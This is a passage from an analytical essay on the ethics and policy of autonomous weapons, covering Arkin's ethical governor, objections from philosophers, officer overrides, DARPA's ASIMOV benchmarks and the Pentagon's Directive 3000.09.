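Pfaff, who teaches ethics at the US Army War College, takes the responsibility gap seriously because people tend to stop following rules they can break without consequences, and an army might learn to blame its machines for human crimes. But he denies that autonomous weapons are evil in themselves. He would spread responsibility among the officials who buy a system, its designers, and its commanders and operators. However, if forty people each played a small part in a disaster, a court may find that none of them did enough wrong to be convicted. Where nobody can intervene, Pfaff would allow a system only if commanders can trust it to perform at least as well as soldiers.

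### Refusing an order

Arkin and colleagues gave "an unequivocal yes" to the question of whether a robot may refuse an unethical order, since soldiers too are bound to obey only lawful ones. They also considered the excuse of following orders, which after the Nuremberg trials required a soldier to believe that the act was permissible and that no other reasonable course was available. They argued that investigators could easily check these conditions in a robot, because its stored beliefs are open to inspection. If the robot meets them, responsibility returns to the people who designed, deployed and commanded it.

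That conclusion fits an argument about autonomy that Matthias (2020) later made in *Dignity and Dissent in Humans and Non-humans*. When an agent follows a moral rule, an observer cannot tell whether it chose to do so or had no alternative. A reasoned refusal removes the doubt, much as turning the wheel shows that someone is steering a car that had been rolling straight downhill. By this standard, an ethical governor never refuses anything. When it blocks a captain's order, it is carrying out an earlier instruction from the people who wrote the constraint.

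Armies routinely limit what captains may do, so there is nothing sinister in this, but it means that the governor's protection depends on the people behind it. Matthias (2011), in *Algorithmic moral control of war robots*, thought that the comparison with Watt's steam governor hid this problem. A steam engine's owner and the governor's designer both want the engine to run at a steady speed. An army wants to win, and a governor that works well will sometimes stop it from attacking. Matthias argued that this conflict of interest makes effective control impossible in the form Arkin proposed.

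"Impossible" seems too strong, because armies also benefit from obeying the law. Arkin told Communications of the ACM that violations can lead to war crimes charges, hurt soldiers' morale and make local people more hostile. But these are long-term interests, and they may matter little to a commander whose unit is losing a battle.

Matthias had two more objections. A steam governor corrects departures from a set value, and he thought moral behaviour does not work this way because it involves conscience and dissent. He also thought the proposal confused laws, rules of just war, rules of engagement and moral rules, which have different properties. The first objection is partly about the name, since Arkin's prototype permits or blocks an attack rather than adjusting it. The second is more serious, because a government can change its rules of engagement overnight, and government permission does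 not make an act moral.

### The officer who overrides

Suppose a company of soldiers is under rocket fire, apparently from the roof of a hospital. The captain has given a warning, and the deadline has passed. The stored constraint forbids every attack on a hospital, so the governor blocks the strike. The captain and a major read the explanation, mark the constraint as overridden and enter their codes, and the robot drops its bomb.

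In one version of the story, the rockets did come from the roof. The hospital had lost its legal protection and the expected deaths were not excessive, so the strike was lawful. The governor blocked it only because a programmer had left out an exception. If an override had been impossible, soldiers might have died because of that omission, and somebody would have had to be held responsible for their deaths too.

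In the other version, the rockets came from an orchard behind the hospital, and the bomb kills forty patients. The governor was right, and the log shows that two officers read its warning about this hospital and went ahead, so they can hardly blame the machine. Almost no responsibility gap remains for this attack, but the officers' decision removed the protection that the governor gave the patients.

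The officers see the same screen in both versions. Whether overrides do more good than harm therefore depends on how well officers can tell the governor's mistakes from its successes. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the governor blocks 100 attacks, of which 90 would have been unlawful and 10 lawful. Officers who judge correctly 80% of the time will restore 8 of the lawful attacks, but they will also permit 18 unlawful ones. If *a* is the share of cases they judge correctly, overrides restore more lawful attacks than unlawful ones only if

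10*a* > 90(1 − *a*), that is, if *a* > 0.9.

The more reliable the governor's refusals are, the better the officers' judgement has to be. Someone who thinks an unlawful attack is worse than a missed lawful one will require even better judgement from them.

Requiring a code from a second person helps only if that person is likely to disagree with the first. The operator's immediate superior may want the attack just as much. A military lawyer outside the chain of command would be a better choice, though there may be no time to reach one.

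Any automatic block creates this dilemma, whether it uses logic or a learned model. One advantage of logic is that the governor can display the exact rule that stopped the attack, so the captain could see that the rule has no provision for hospitals used to fire rockets. A neural network that only rated the strike as "probably unlawful" would give the officers much less to check.

### Who should control the constraints

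In the interview with Reisener and Lehr, Matthias objected that unknown military officials write the rules of engagement in secret and never have to account for them to the public. He said that the point of morality is to decide impartially, and that impartial rules will sometimes favour the enemy. No army, he said, wants to program such rules into its weapons. He wanted independent outsiders to design the moral software under democratic control, and he wanted its code to be open to the public. He added that the enemy also has an interest in seeing the code.

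Matthias illustrated the problem with rules from the war in Kosovo that Arkin had reproduced. One rule protects civilians and civilian objects. Another, as he read it, would make any aircraft flying in enemy airspace a lawful target, including an airliner. The example shows that such rules are a poor moral guide, but the governor can handle the conflict because a prohibition outweighs an obligation. The airliner would be safe as long as the robot recognised it as civilian.

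The demand for openness is reasonable for the constraints that come from the laws of war, since the Geneva Conventions are already public. The exact distances and thresholds are harder to publish, because they would tell an enemy how close to a clinic it could place a rocket launcher to avoid attack. Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems*, suggest a more flexible standard. They note that a machine has no motive of its own to behave ethically, so the motive has to come from its manufacturers, its users and society's regulators, each of whom needs enough transparency for their own purposes. For weapons, this might mean letting an independent inspector read the thresholds in confidence.

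No arrangement of this kind restrains a government that can replace the software. Matthias recalled that some soldiers refused to shoot at their fellow citizens during the Arab Spring, and said that a machine would not have refused. A dictatorship could also reverse an ethical program instead of removing it, because a robot that can predict which action would hurt someone would need little change to choose that action. In three experiments with ethical robots, researchers found it remarkably easy to make them behave competitively or aggressively.

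Alan Winfield, whose group built the robots that rescued others from a hole, has come to doubt whether ethical robots should be built. In *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't*, Winfield (2025) distinguished ethics for robots from ethics for the humans who make and use them, and called the human ethics a much more pressing concern. Matthias's objections similarly count against relying on a governor to check the government that owns it, and they would apply equally to a governor that used no logic.

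### Whether rules can capture moral judgement

*Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (Purves, Jenkins and Strawser, 2015) raised two objections that do not depend on who writes the rules. The first is that nobody can turn moral judgement into a procedure for a computer to follow. The paper cites philosophers, such as Jonathan Dancy, who doubt that general principles have much to do with morality. It also cites defenders of principles, including John Stuart Mill, who wrote that human affairs are too complicated for rules without exceptions. Someone who accepts a moral theory still needs judgement to see what it requires in a particular case.

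A programmer might give an autonomous weapon the rule "do not shoot at anyone who is carrying a wounded person". Fighters may then start carrying wounded comrades as cover while they shoot, so the programmer adds an exception for people who are firing a weapon. That exception could let the weapon shoot a medic who fires a flare to call for help while carrying a patient. The programmer can fix this case too, but only after thinking of it, whereas a soldier might understand what the medic was doing without any rule about flares.

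Charisi and colleagues were more moderate, thinking that written principles work best in limited domains where designers can predict the situations a machine will meet. Elsewhere, a designer has to give each abstract term one clear interpretation, which removes much of its meaning. Moral theories also conflict. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a rescue robot. Under one theory, the robot should decide by the number of people in each group, while under another that number is irrelevant and everyone should have an equal chance of rescue.

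In *Mors ex Machina*, Bloomfield and Vurdubakis objected to reducing ethics to formal rules with no human body behind them. They compared Arkin's robot to the knight in a story by Italo Calvino, an empty suit of armour that follows the code of chivalry perfectly.

Unlike Sparrow's, this objection is an argument against using logic. Arkin and Bringsjord's group had a partial defence, because neither proposed to encode all of morality or to reconcile rival moral theories. But the law sometimes requires judgement too, most obviously about whether expected civilian deaths are excessive. The objection is therefore strong against a table of permitted deaths but weak against a rule that keeps an aircraft inside a kill zone.

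The argument that written rules cannot capture moral judgement is also weaker against machines in general than it was in 2015. Even if the argument is right, a machine might acquire something like moral judgement from examples, and language models can already apply a general principle to cases that nobody listed. An army that relied on such a model would lose most of what attracted people to logic, because nobody could prove beforehand what the model would decide. Learning from examples would not avoid the choice between moral theories either. Charisi and colleagues point out that a designer who makes a system attend to the consequences of actions, and not to motives, has already made that choice.

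### Lawful killing for the wrong reasons

The second objection from Purves and colleagues would apply even to a machine whose decisions were always right. They ask us to imagine a racist who longs to kill people of a certain ethnicity. When their country invades his, he joins the army, fights in a just cause and obeys every law of war, but he kills out of hatred. Most of us think something is wrong with his conduct even though each killing is lawful. They make a similar point about a sociopath who obeys the rules but is unmoved by moral reasons. A machine resembles the sociopath because it cannot act for moral reasons, so an army that used such machines widely would be like one that deliberately recruited sociopaths.

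An army lawyer could reply that the laws of war regulate what soldiers may attack and how, but mostly do not regulate their motives. A racist soldier commits no war crime by shooting enemy soldiers who are lawful targets. If an army rejected a lawful autonomous weapon for lacking the right motives, the same objection would apply to the artillery shells it already uses.

Purves and colleagues could answer that a shell does not choose its target, so the reasons that matter are those of the gunner who fires it. This distinction is fair, but it is less clear for a robot with the governor, because the governor's constraints record human reasons for protecting hospitals and attacking convoys, and the robot acts on those reasons. The robot still chooses which vehicle to attack and when, but only within narrow limits.

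They thought their objection always counts against autonomous weapons but can be outweighed, for example if the machines made far fewer mistakes than soldiers. They accepted that a land mine able to recognise civilians would be worse than an ordinary mine in one respect, because it would choose whom to kill without moral reasons, but better at sparing the innocent. The objection therefore cannot settle whether to use such weapons without a comparison with soldiers. It applies to all autonomous killing, whether a logical prover or a neural network controls the weapon.

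### Dignity

The philosopher Peter Asaro argued in 2012 that people have a duty not to delegate the decision to kill to a machine. The right to life protects people from arbitrary killing, and in his view a killing is arbitrary unless a human being has considered whether it is justified. He compared this with a criminal trial, where a defendant is entitled to a human judge even if a computer would reach the same verdict. Christof Heyns similarly wrote in his 2013 report to the United Nations that, even if robots could obey the laws of war, it might be inherently wrong to give them power over life and death, because they lack morality and mortality and cannot deliberate as a person can before killing.

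Sparrow came to a related position in 2016, based on the respect that enemies owe one another. He argued that an autonomous weapon either fails to express this respect or expresses disrespect. *Robots and Respect: A Response to Robert Sparrow*, published the same year, called the difference between these weapons and accepted ones illusory.

The reply to the dignity argument is strong. A gunner twenty kilometres away fires at a map reference and never considers the man in the trench as an individual. Dying over several hours from a shell fragment is no more dignified than being killed by a robot's bullet, and the victim may never know which hit him. If dignity requires somebody to think about each victim, much of modern warfare violates it too.

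Asaro's argument can survive this because it is about the decision to attack, not how the death feels. The gunner's commander decided to attack that trench at that moment. A commander who sends out a robot also makes a decision, but a less specific one, often hours before the attack. The difference is one of degree, so Asaro's argument is strongest against weapons with broad target classes and long missions.

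The dignity objection also has a difficult implication. Suppose that in otherwise similar attacks soldiers would kill ten civilians and robots would kill seven. Anyone who rejects the robots solely on grounds of dignity has to hold that the way those seven would die matters more than the lives of the other three. Some people take this view of torture and slavery, which they would forbid even if allowing them would save lives. The view is less obviously right when the choice is between being bombed by soldiers and being bombed by robots.

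Asaro and Heyns objected to any machine that decides to kill, whether or not it uses logic. The proportionality table in the governor of Arkin's prototype offends against dignity in a more specific way, because its fixed rates of exchange come close to giving lives a price. Immanuel Kant, as Matthias quotes him, held that something with a price can be replaced by an equivalent, while a person has dignity, which has no equivalent. Human commanders also trade civilian lives for military gains, but they do so one attack at a time and can still decide that the next one is not worth it.

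## What the military did with the research

The US Army could fund Arkin without answering any of these objections because it was paying for a survey and a demonstration, not a weapon. Arkin delivered both, but no armed robot is known to have used the governor afterwards.

### A small grant and little feedback

Georgia Tech's *Robot Ethics Proposal Funded By DoD* (2006) put the grant at $290,000 over three years (a later interview gave $300,000) and promised "a fundamental contribution toward the deployment of intelligent robotic weaponry". Arkin told Communications of the ACM that he had raised robot ethics at a meeting about the army's heavy investment in robotics and, to his surprise, "wasn't laughed out of the room". But the grant was far smaller than any he had previously received from the Defense Department, and he suggested that the amount might reflect how enthusiastic the department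 was about the subject.

Arkin's final report, from September 2009, shows that the money paid for only three half-time graduate students, one undergraduate for about two days a week, and a tenth of his own time. The number 611102 on its cover is the army's budget code for basic research, the earliest stage of Pentagon research funding. A project at that stage usually has no weapon programme ready to use it, so someone has to persuade another office to pay for the next step.

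Arkin reported that his team had met both of its goals, which were to gauge opinion on lethal robots and to embed an ethical code in a robot's controller. A prototype in a simulator was enough to meet the second goal, so the claim is fair, but it does not mean that the army had received a component it could install.

The armed forces heard about the work. Of the 26 talks listed in the final report, five were at American military events. Arkin spoke at the Navy's surface warfare centre in Dahlgren, at an army robotics workshop in Detroit, at a Pentagon workshop on intelligent autonomy and at an Air Force symposium on unmanned aircraft. In April 2009 he briefed the Army Science Board, which was probably the most useful audience he could have had because it was then studying armed ground robots.

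As far as anyone outside the Defense Department can tell, none of this led it to order the software. When Communications of the ACM asked whether the department would use the architecture, Arkin replied that researchers hand in a project and get "little or no feedback". He added that the department kept talking to him, which might mean it wanted the research to continue. The lack of feedback is weak evidence either way, since Arkin would have seen much the same response whether the department had studied the governor and rejected it or had filed the report unread.

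Five years later, in September 2014, Arkin gave a talk to scientists at the Army Research Laboratory, described in *Seeking the ethical robot* (McNally, 2014). He told them that he did not know how to program a robot to be good, but did know how to add constraints that would make it refuse in some circumstances. He also asked what a weapon should do if it detects a school bus in the last few seconds before impact, when there is no time to "call home". One army researcher called the subject "particularly thorny", and a contractor said such talks helped counter tunnel vision. The laboratory held such seminars frequently, so the invitation shows little more than curiosity.

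By 2017 Arkin was describing the project more modestly than his university had in 2006. He told Weng that the system "was not intended to be fielded", and that he hoped others might take its core ideas into the real world. The final report never proposed fielding it either, so there was no finished product for the army to abandon.

### No weapon to put it in

Arkin's governor can work only on a weapon whose own software proposes attacks, and American forces in Iraq and Afghanistan had hardly any such weapons. The Predator and its larger successor, the Reaper, carried out the drone strikes of both wars with a pilot and a sensor operator at the controls. The drones' software proposed no attacks, so the governor would have had nothing to check.

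The armed ground robots were no more suitable. The army sent three SWORDS robots to Iraq in 2007, each with a machine gun that a soldier controlled remotely. They reportedly never fired in combat.

The army programme most likely to need Arkin's research was Future Combat Systems, a modernisation effort that was supposed to produce armed unmanned vehicles. Defense Secretary Robert Gates proposed cancelling its new manned vehicles in April 2009, objecting that they did not reflect what the army had learned about roadside bombs and close combat in Iraq and Afghanistan. The Pentagon ended the programme in June, after the army had spent roughly $18 billion on it and three months before Arkin delivered his final report. The ethics of robots played no visible part in the decision. An armed version of the MULE robot survived in a successor programme until 2011, when the army cancelled that too.

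Engineers could have adapted the governor to check human decisions, so the lack of an autonomous host does not fully explain why nobody used it. On 3 October 2015, a crewed American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. The crew had mistaken it for a nearby Taliban-held building. Shortly before firing, they sent the target's coordinates to their headquarters, which had the hospital on its no-strike list, but nobody there noticed the match.

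A program that compared each aim point with the list could have raised an alarm. This is far simpler than telling a fighter from a civilian, and it requires no autonomy. The first useful governor might have been one that checked the aim points of human gunners, although it would still have depended on people to keep the list current, send it to the right place and act on the alarm.

The US Air Force is now developing a more plausible platform for this research, the Collaborative Combat Aircraft, unmanned jets that are to fly alongside crewed fighters. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), the programme emphasises "compliance by design", or building legal and operational constraints into the aircraft. This resembles what Arkin wanted, but people keep the final decision to use force. The phrase also leaves open how the constraints work, so engineers could satisfy it with a list of forbidden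 areas and no formal logic.

### A governor for patients and carers

Arkin's laboratory did find another use for the governor, in a project it ran with Tufts University for the National Science Foundation. Parkinson's disease can stiffen the muscles of the face, so that patients look bored or hostile when they are neither. Carers lose the signals they rely on, and the relationship suffers. Arkin told Weng that his group had built an "intervening ethical governor" for a robot that sits with the patient and carer and steps in when one of them starts shouting or leaves the room.

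The group replaced the military version's constraints with more general rules, drawn from occupational therapy guides instead of the laws of war. They also extended the adaptor, which had kept a guilt score for the armed robot, to estimate the carer's empathy and the patient's shame and embarrassment. The robot uses small non-verbal cues to steer the conversation before it escalates.

The military governor could safely do nothing, but the new one, designed for care, has to respond to what two people do, and doing nothing while they quarrel is a failure. Both versions have the grounding problem. Arkin said the hard part was recognising when somebody was losing their dignity, which is no easier to define for a camera than taking part in hostilities. But a mistake in a living room causes only an awkward interruption, so researchers could try the system on people and correct it.

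The military governor's closest known descendant was a system for handling family arguments. By February 2017, researchers were testing it on volunteers aged 50 or older. They had not yet tried it with patients, but planned to in the last year of the grant. Arkin also imagined versions for parents with teenagers and for married couples.

### The Navy and moral competence

In 2014 the Office of Naval Research awarded a five-year grant that press reports in May put at $7.5 million, about 25 times Arkin's grant. Matthias Scheutz of Tufts was the principal investigator, working with Brown University and Bringsjord's group at Rensselaer. Paul Bello, a co-author of the 2006 proposal, oversaw the grant for the Navy and could direct money to the idea.

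The aim was broader than making robots kill lawfully. According to Rensselaer, Scheutz defined moral competence roughly as the ability to learn, reason with, act on and talk about the laws and conventions on which people tend to agree. In the example given, an unarmed robot medic carrying urgent medicine to a field hospital finds a marine with a broken thigh bone. It must decide whether to stop and, if it does, whether it may cause him extreme pain by pulling the leg straight to prevent fatal bleeding.

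Bringsjord argued that "no finite ruleset created ahead of time" could cover every scenario in war, so he wanted the robot to be capable of deeper reasoning as well as quick checks. This directly challenges Arkin's reliance on stored rules. It is also in some tension with the appeal of the 2006 method, because a robot that reasons through unforeseen cases may reach conclusions that no overseer has seen, even if every step is valid.

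The researchers built and tested parts of this in laboratories, including the layered reasoning system at Rensselaer. Scheutz's laboratory demonstrated a small humanoid robot that refused an order to walk off a table because doing so was unsafe, then obeyed once the experimenter promised to catch it. Bertram Malle of Brown, Scheutz and others studied what people expect of machines. In one experiment, participants felt more strongly that a robot should sacrifice one person to save four than that a human should, and they blamed a robot more than a human for failing to.

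The finding that people may blame a machine for doing nothing would worry a weapons designer, because doing nothing is the governor's safe default. But none of the demonstrations involved a weapon, and the Navy is not known to have installed any of the software in one. The grant, like Arkin's, paid for university research.

### Missions that people can check beforehand

At the Naval Postgraduate School in Monterey, California, researchers led by Don Brutzman took a plainer approach to unmanned vessels. They had the advantage of working on vehicles the Navy already used, and they tried to keep the logic simple enough for officers to follow. This work led to their tests of submarines that stay out of forbidden regions.

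In this method, a mission is a chart of goals, such as "search area A" or "return to the ship". Each goal can end in only three ways: the vehicle succeeds, it fails, or it detects that it cannot continue without breaking a constraint. Each ending leads to another goal or to the end of the mission. Since the chart is finite, people or software can trace every path through it before launch. An officer might discover that one path allows the vehicle to fire a warning shot before it has identified the other ship.

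The proof covers much less than the one Bringsjord and colleagues wanted. It covers the order of the steps but not the vehicle's recognition of a ship. This narrow scope is also its strength, because commanders already write and approve missions as sequences of tasks and need to be only a little more exact to use the method. Later scenarios included a sailor overboard, pirates seizing a merchant ship and an encounter with a hospital ship. People remain in charge of any lethal force in the missions.

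The group wrote languages for describing missions and software for checking them, and ran the missions mainly in simulation. The Navy has not announced an armed vessel that relies on the method. Still, this was probably the closest of the American projects to military use, because it required neither a new kind of weapon nor a robot that could reason about morality.

### Weapons that refuse protected targets

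Australian researchers proposed putting the veto into ordinary weapons. From about 2018, Jason Scholz, a defence scientist, and Jai Galliott, an ethicist at the University of New South Wales, argued for what they called "minimally-just" AI. They imagined a guided weapon that a person aims and fires in the usual way, but that breaks off the attack if it detects a red cross or another protected symbol at the target as it approaches. They contrasted this with "maximally-just" machines such as Arkin's, which would have to judge whether the attack as a whole is lawful.

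Arkin's robot has to establish that a target is a combatant, while the Australian weapon only needs to recognise a short list of things it must not hit. If the software misses the red cross on a hospital, the weapon carries out a strike that a human had already ordered and that would have gone ahead without the software. A 70% failure rate would be catastrophic in an autonomous weapon, but a veto that failed that often would still save some hospitals.

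There are three complications:

- A missile that breaks off has to come down somewhere, and the alternative spot may not be empty.
- An enemy could paint red crosses on ammunition stores. This is already a war crime, but a weapon that obeys the symbol automatically would make the crime more rewarding.
- Crews who trust the veto may check their targets less carefully, which could cancel the benefit.

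Only the last of these could easily leave civilians worse off than existing weapons do, and an army could measure it in exercises.

Australia's defence research centre for trusted autonomous systems supported the company Athena AI in building software that flags hospitals and other protected objects in drone video. The software advises a human operator and does not block a shot. No armed force has announced a missile that automatically aborts its attack when it detects a protected symbol, although such a missile would address the question Arkin put to the army in 2014 about the school bus.

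Australian defence scientists also published a method for ethical AI in 2021. It consists of a checklist, a risk matrix and a plan for legal and ethical assurance. These are documents for the people who develop and buy a system, and they add nothing to the weapon itself.

### A benchmark instead of a constraint

DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, has also turned from controlling weapons to assessing them, but it wants quantitative measures. *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024), a call for proposals issued that January, sought ways to measure how ethically difficult a military scenario is and how ready an autonomous weapon is to act ethically in it. In December DARPA (2024) announced contracts with CoVar, Kitware, Lockheed Martin, RTX, Saab, Systems & Technology Research and the University of New South Wales. The programme does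 not build weapons or design algorithms for them.

A constraint is a rule that a weapon's software applies to each attack during a mission. If the rule is "do not mark a target within 50 metres of a bystander", the software checks the distance and blocks the marking if the target is too close. A benchmark measures how often the software breaks such a rule in tests before the weapon is sent. Testers might run 1,000 simulated missions with bystanders nearby and find that in 300 of them the software marked a target too close to a bystander. They report the figure, but a commander may still send the weapon.

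Constraints and benchmarks also fail differently. If a weapon's camera misses a bystander, the constraint has no effect and leaves no sign of the failure. In a benchmark test, the testers would detect the miss because they know where they put the bystander. But benchmark results can mislead if the real town is unlike the simulated one, whereas a constraint applies wherever the weapon is used. An army could sensibly use both, and test a governor with a benchmark before relying on it.

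DARPA modelled its "autonomy readiness levels" on the technology readiness levels that engineers have used since the 1970s to rate how mature an invention is. Contractors had to start from the Defense Department's five principles for AI (responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable) and break each one down into things a computer can observe in a test, such as whether the weapon respected a no-strike list. The plan had two 12-month phases, the second optional. By the end of the first, a benchmark had to be able to score 80% of the scenarios put to it and return the correct level in 68% of repeated trials with slight variations. Both targets rose to 95% in the second phase.

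Those targets apply to the benchmark, not the weapons, so a benchmark could meet all of them while showing that every weapon tested was unfit for use.

The call also required "test ports", points where testers can read the information a weapon's software uses to reach a decision. DARPA wanted to know whether the software had reasoned well, not just whether the outcome was acceptable. Checking the reasoning would be much easier with a logical governor than with a large neural network. This part of the case for explicit rules still holds, although the programme does not require weapons to use them.

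Like Arkin's prototype, ASIMOV largely sets the grounding problem aside. DARPA acknowledged that artificial data cannot fully reproduce real sensor data, but said it wanted to measure how weapons reason about difficult engagements, not how well they detect objects. This division of work is reasonable as long as the sensors are tested elsewhere.

### Who sets the test

A philosopher from a rejected team mocked the awards, telling The New Republic that paying Raytheon, now part of RTX, to work out the ethics of weapons it would make was "kind of an Onion headline". When asked whether it worried him that contractors might set the ethical terms for their own weapons, Peter Asaro replied that "they do anyway". There is plainly a conflict of interest, which DARPA's plan partly addressed with an advisory group on ethics and law and a separate government team to check the benchmarks.

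Asaro's deeper objection was that ethics "isn't quantitative", because people develop moral character by making poor decisions and learning from them. That may be true of character, but a benchmark can instead measure how often a drone marks targets next to bystanders. The objection is stronger against a single score for how "responsible" or "equitable" a weapon is.

The New Republic also suggested that DARPA's decision to divide the money into small awards might mean its leaders thought the research a dead end. This inference is weak, because the original call had already announced that DARPA expected to make several awards and then narrow the field. Rebecca Crootof, a law professor and visiting scholar at the agency, gave a better account of its doubts when she said it would be useful to show "more definitively" whether or not a computer can capture ethics. The programme's manager, T. J.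 Klausutis, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible."

DARPA requested $5 million for ASIMOV in 2024 and $22 million for 2025. Kitware alone received a contract worth $3.9 million, 13 times Arkin's whole grant. Measuring the ethics of weapons is thus better funded than building ethics into them was in 2006, but it still receives far less money than the weapons themselves. Defense One (2026) reported that the budget of the Pentagon's lead office for drone warfare would rise from $226 million to $54 billion under the spending proposal for 2027. The proposed budget is about 2,500 times DARPA's 2025 request for ASIMOV.

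### A drone that noticed bystanders and ignored them

The most informative result so far comes from *REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for the ethical readiness of autonomous systems. The researchers thank DARPA without naming ASIMOV, but their work is almost certainly connected to that programme. Several of them work for Kitware, they use ASIMOV's five principles and readiness levels, and their simulator comes from Duality AI, which had announced a partnership with Kitware's ASIMOV team (Duality AI, 2025).

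Diller and colleagues tested a simulated quadcopter that searches an area for military equipment, such as a mobile radar, and reports or marks it. They generated 215 configurations, varying the number of civilians, their distance from the target, and other factors. The drone classified enemies and bystanders well and usually accomplished its mission, but it often marked targets close to bystanders, even in easy conditions. They concluded that nobody should deploy it where civilians are likely to be.

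The cause may be that the drone had no rule about where bystanders were. It could mark a target once its software was confident enough, had seen the object from several angles and had labelled it consistently from frame to frame. None of these published conditions mentions bystanders, although the drone could see them. A single constraint of Arkin's kind might have fixed much of the problem the benchmark found, provided that the software measured distances correctly.

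The scores need careful reading. Each task has a difficulty from 0 to 100, and the drone earns that number if it passes. For a group of tasks, the score is the lowest number among those it passed, and a separate "confidence" figure gives the share it passed. Their own example produces this:

| | Task of difficulty 30 | Task of difficulty 50 | Task of difficulty 80 | Score | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
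| Run 1 | Pass | Pass | Pass | 30 | 100% |
| Run 2 | Fail | Pass | Pass | 50 | 67% |

Diller and colleagues point out that failing the easiest task raises the score from 30 to 50, and they report both figures for that reason. But a buyer who looked only at the score would prefer the drone that failed.

Difficulty scores have a similar quirk. A test is rated only as hard as its easiest factor, so a flight at high altitude in thick fog gets a difficulty of 10 if there is no rain. This keeps a drone from getting too much credit for a pass, but it also makes a failure in thick fog look like a failure in easy conditions. Some of the tests rated easy may therefore have been harder than their scores suggest.

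### Weighing proportionality by formula

*Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (2025) is probably a second paper from the programme. Akay, Tolley and Abbass, who wrote it, work at the University of New South Wales and acknowledge money from the US Defense Department. Arizona State University's *ASU researchers awarded DARPA contract to develop framework for measuring ethical readiness* describes the New South Wales project, "Adversarial Generative Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems", under the ethicist Deane-Peter Baker. Akay, Tolley and Abbass asked how a computer should weigh different ethical measures against each other when it runs too many simulations for people to judge each one.

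They assumed that somebody had already solved the problem of measuring things like proportionality, which is a very large assumption. Then they invented figures for two scenarios. In the first, protecting one's own troops is more prominent, with average scores of 15 for protection and 4 for proportionality. The second is ethically more complex, and the averages are 8 and 10. Three formulas for the weights gave these totals:

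| Source of the weights | Weight of protection | Weight of proportionality | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of the variation across scenarios | 0.54 | 0.46 | 9.94 | 8.92 |
| Difference from a human expert's expectations | 0.07 | 0.93 | 4.77 | 9.86 |
| Difference from the other measure | 0.50 | 0.50 | 9.50 | 9.00 |

A higher total means the weapon is better suited to the scenario. Two formulas favour the first scenario and one favours the second, so the recommendation on where the army should use the weapon depends on the choice of formula. Akay and colleagues concluded that the calculation has to include human judgement.

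However, Akay and colleagues include proportionality in a peculiar way. Their second formula gives a measure more weight the further the simulation departs from what the expert expected. If the expert had predicted the variation in proportionality exactly, its weight would have been zero. They also suggest that if casualties are high in every scenario, and so vary little, casualties should count for less. That makes sense for choosing between options that are equally bad on this measure, but it would be a bad way to decide whether to attack at all. Yet they propose that a weapon could use such weights to decide whether to fire, which would make the benchmark part of the weapon.

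*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) concerns language models that advise commanders. It calls benchmarks necessary but insufficient, because they cannot resolve disputes about responsibility, lawfulness or dignity, or reveal everything a system will do in real conditions.

ASIMOV's outcome is still unclear. DARPA's programme page, *ASIMOV*, listed no results in January 2026, and the agency does not appear to have announced a second phase, final results or a closure since then. On the original timetable, the optional second phase would finish around the end of 2026.

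## Human judgement as official policy

On 21 November 2012, the Defense Department issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on human judgement in the use of autonomous weapons. DARPA began looking for ways to measure the ethics of these weapons twelve years later, in 2024. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) describes the directive as the first policy by any country on fully autonomous weapons, and notes that it came out two days after the group's own report calling for a ban.

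The Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) and its replacement of the same name (2023) both require designers to allow for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Neither version requires a weapon to reason about law or ethics, or mentions machines that do. The nearest phrase in the 2023 text is a weapon's "target selection and engagement logic", where "logic" means whatever procedure picks the targets, which could be a neural network.

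The policy allows a weapon to attack without a person approving each strike. The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that "human judgment" means broader involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon. Suppose a captain sends out a weapon at noon to hunt tanks, and it finds one twenty minutes later. In Arkin's design, the software would check an attack on that tank against its stored laws and orders before firing. Under the policy, the captain applies the law at noon, based on what she expects the weapon to encounter, and the weapon has to operate as she intended. Engineers could install a governor to help ensure that it does, but the governor would not replace her judgement.

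Neither version defines "appropriate". Human Rights Watch (2023) called this a missed opportunity, and the Arms Control Association made the same complaint. The vagueness has a practical justification, because a crew with seconds to stop a missile cannot exercise the same kind of judgement as a drone operator who has watched a house for two days. But it also makes the rule very hard to break, because critics have no stated standard for disputing the department's claim that a weapon's level of human judgement is appropriate.

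### Senior review

The directive classes a homing missile as semi-autonomous if an operator has chosen the particular tanks it attacks, and as autonomous if it searches for any tank of a certain model. The missile and its software could be the same in both cases.

Autonomous weapons need special approval unless an exemption applies. The most important exemption covers supervised defences, such as Phalanx, that protect a crewed ship or an inhabited base from sudden attack, as long as they fire at objects and not at people. The 2023 version of the directive extended this exemption to the defence of unmanned vehicles.

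For other autonomous weapons, two under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon before formal development begins. A similar panel must approve it before troops receive it. At the first review, the officials check that the design allows for human judgement and accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets, and that attacks will end within the time and area the commander intends. At the second, they look for test results, trained operators and a completed legal review.

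Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the revision, said that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) also states that American policy does not ban autonomous weapons, contrary to news reports. The approval process does not cover early laboratory research, so a project like Arkin's would not have needed approval.

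Nobody outside the department can tell how strict the reviews are. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had gone through review.

Scharre (2023), in *Noteworthy*, called the revision the first major update to the directive since 2012, when he led the group that drafted it. Horowitz described the changes as relatively minor, but several matter for a comparison with Arkin's constraints.

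| | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on an attack | Time | Time, area and other relevant constraints |
| What testing should achieve | "Ensure" that the weapon works as expected | Provide "sufficient confidence" that it does |
| Loss of the radio link | A semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned vehicle may not select new targets | No separate rule |
| Urgent waiver of the senior review | Cannot remove the legal review | No such exception, though another paragraph still requires a legal review |
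| Principles for AI | None | Five |

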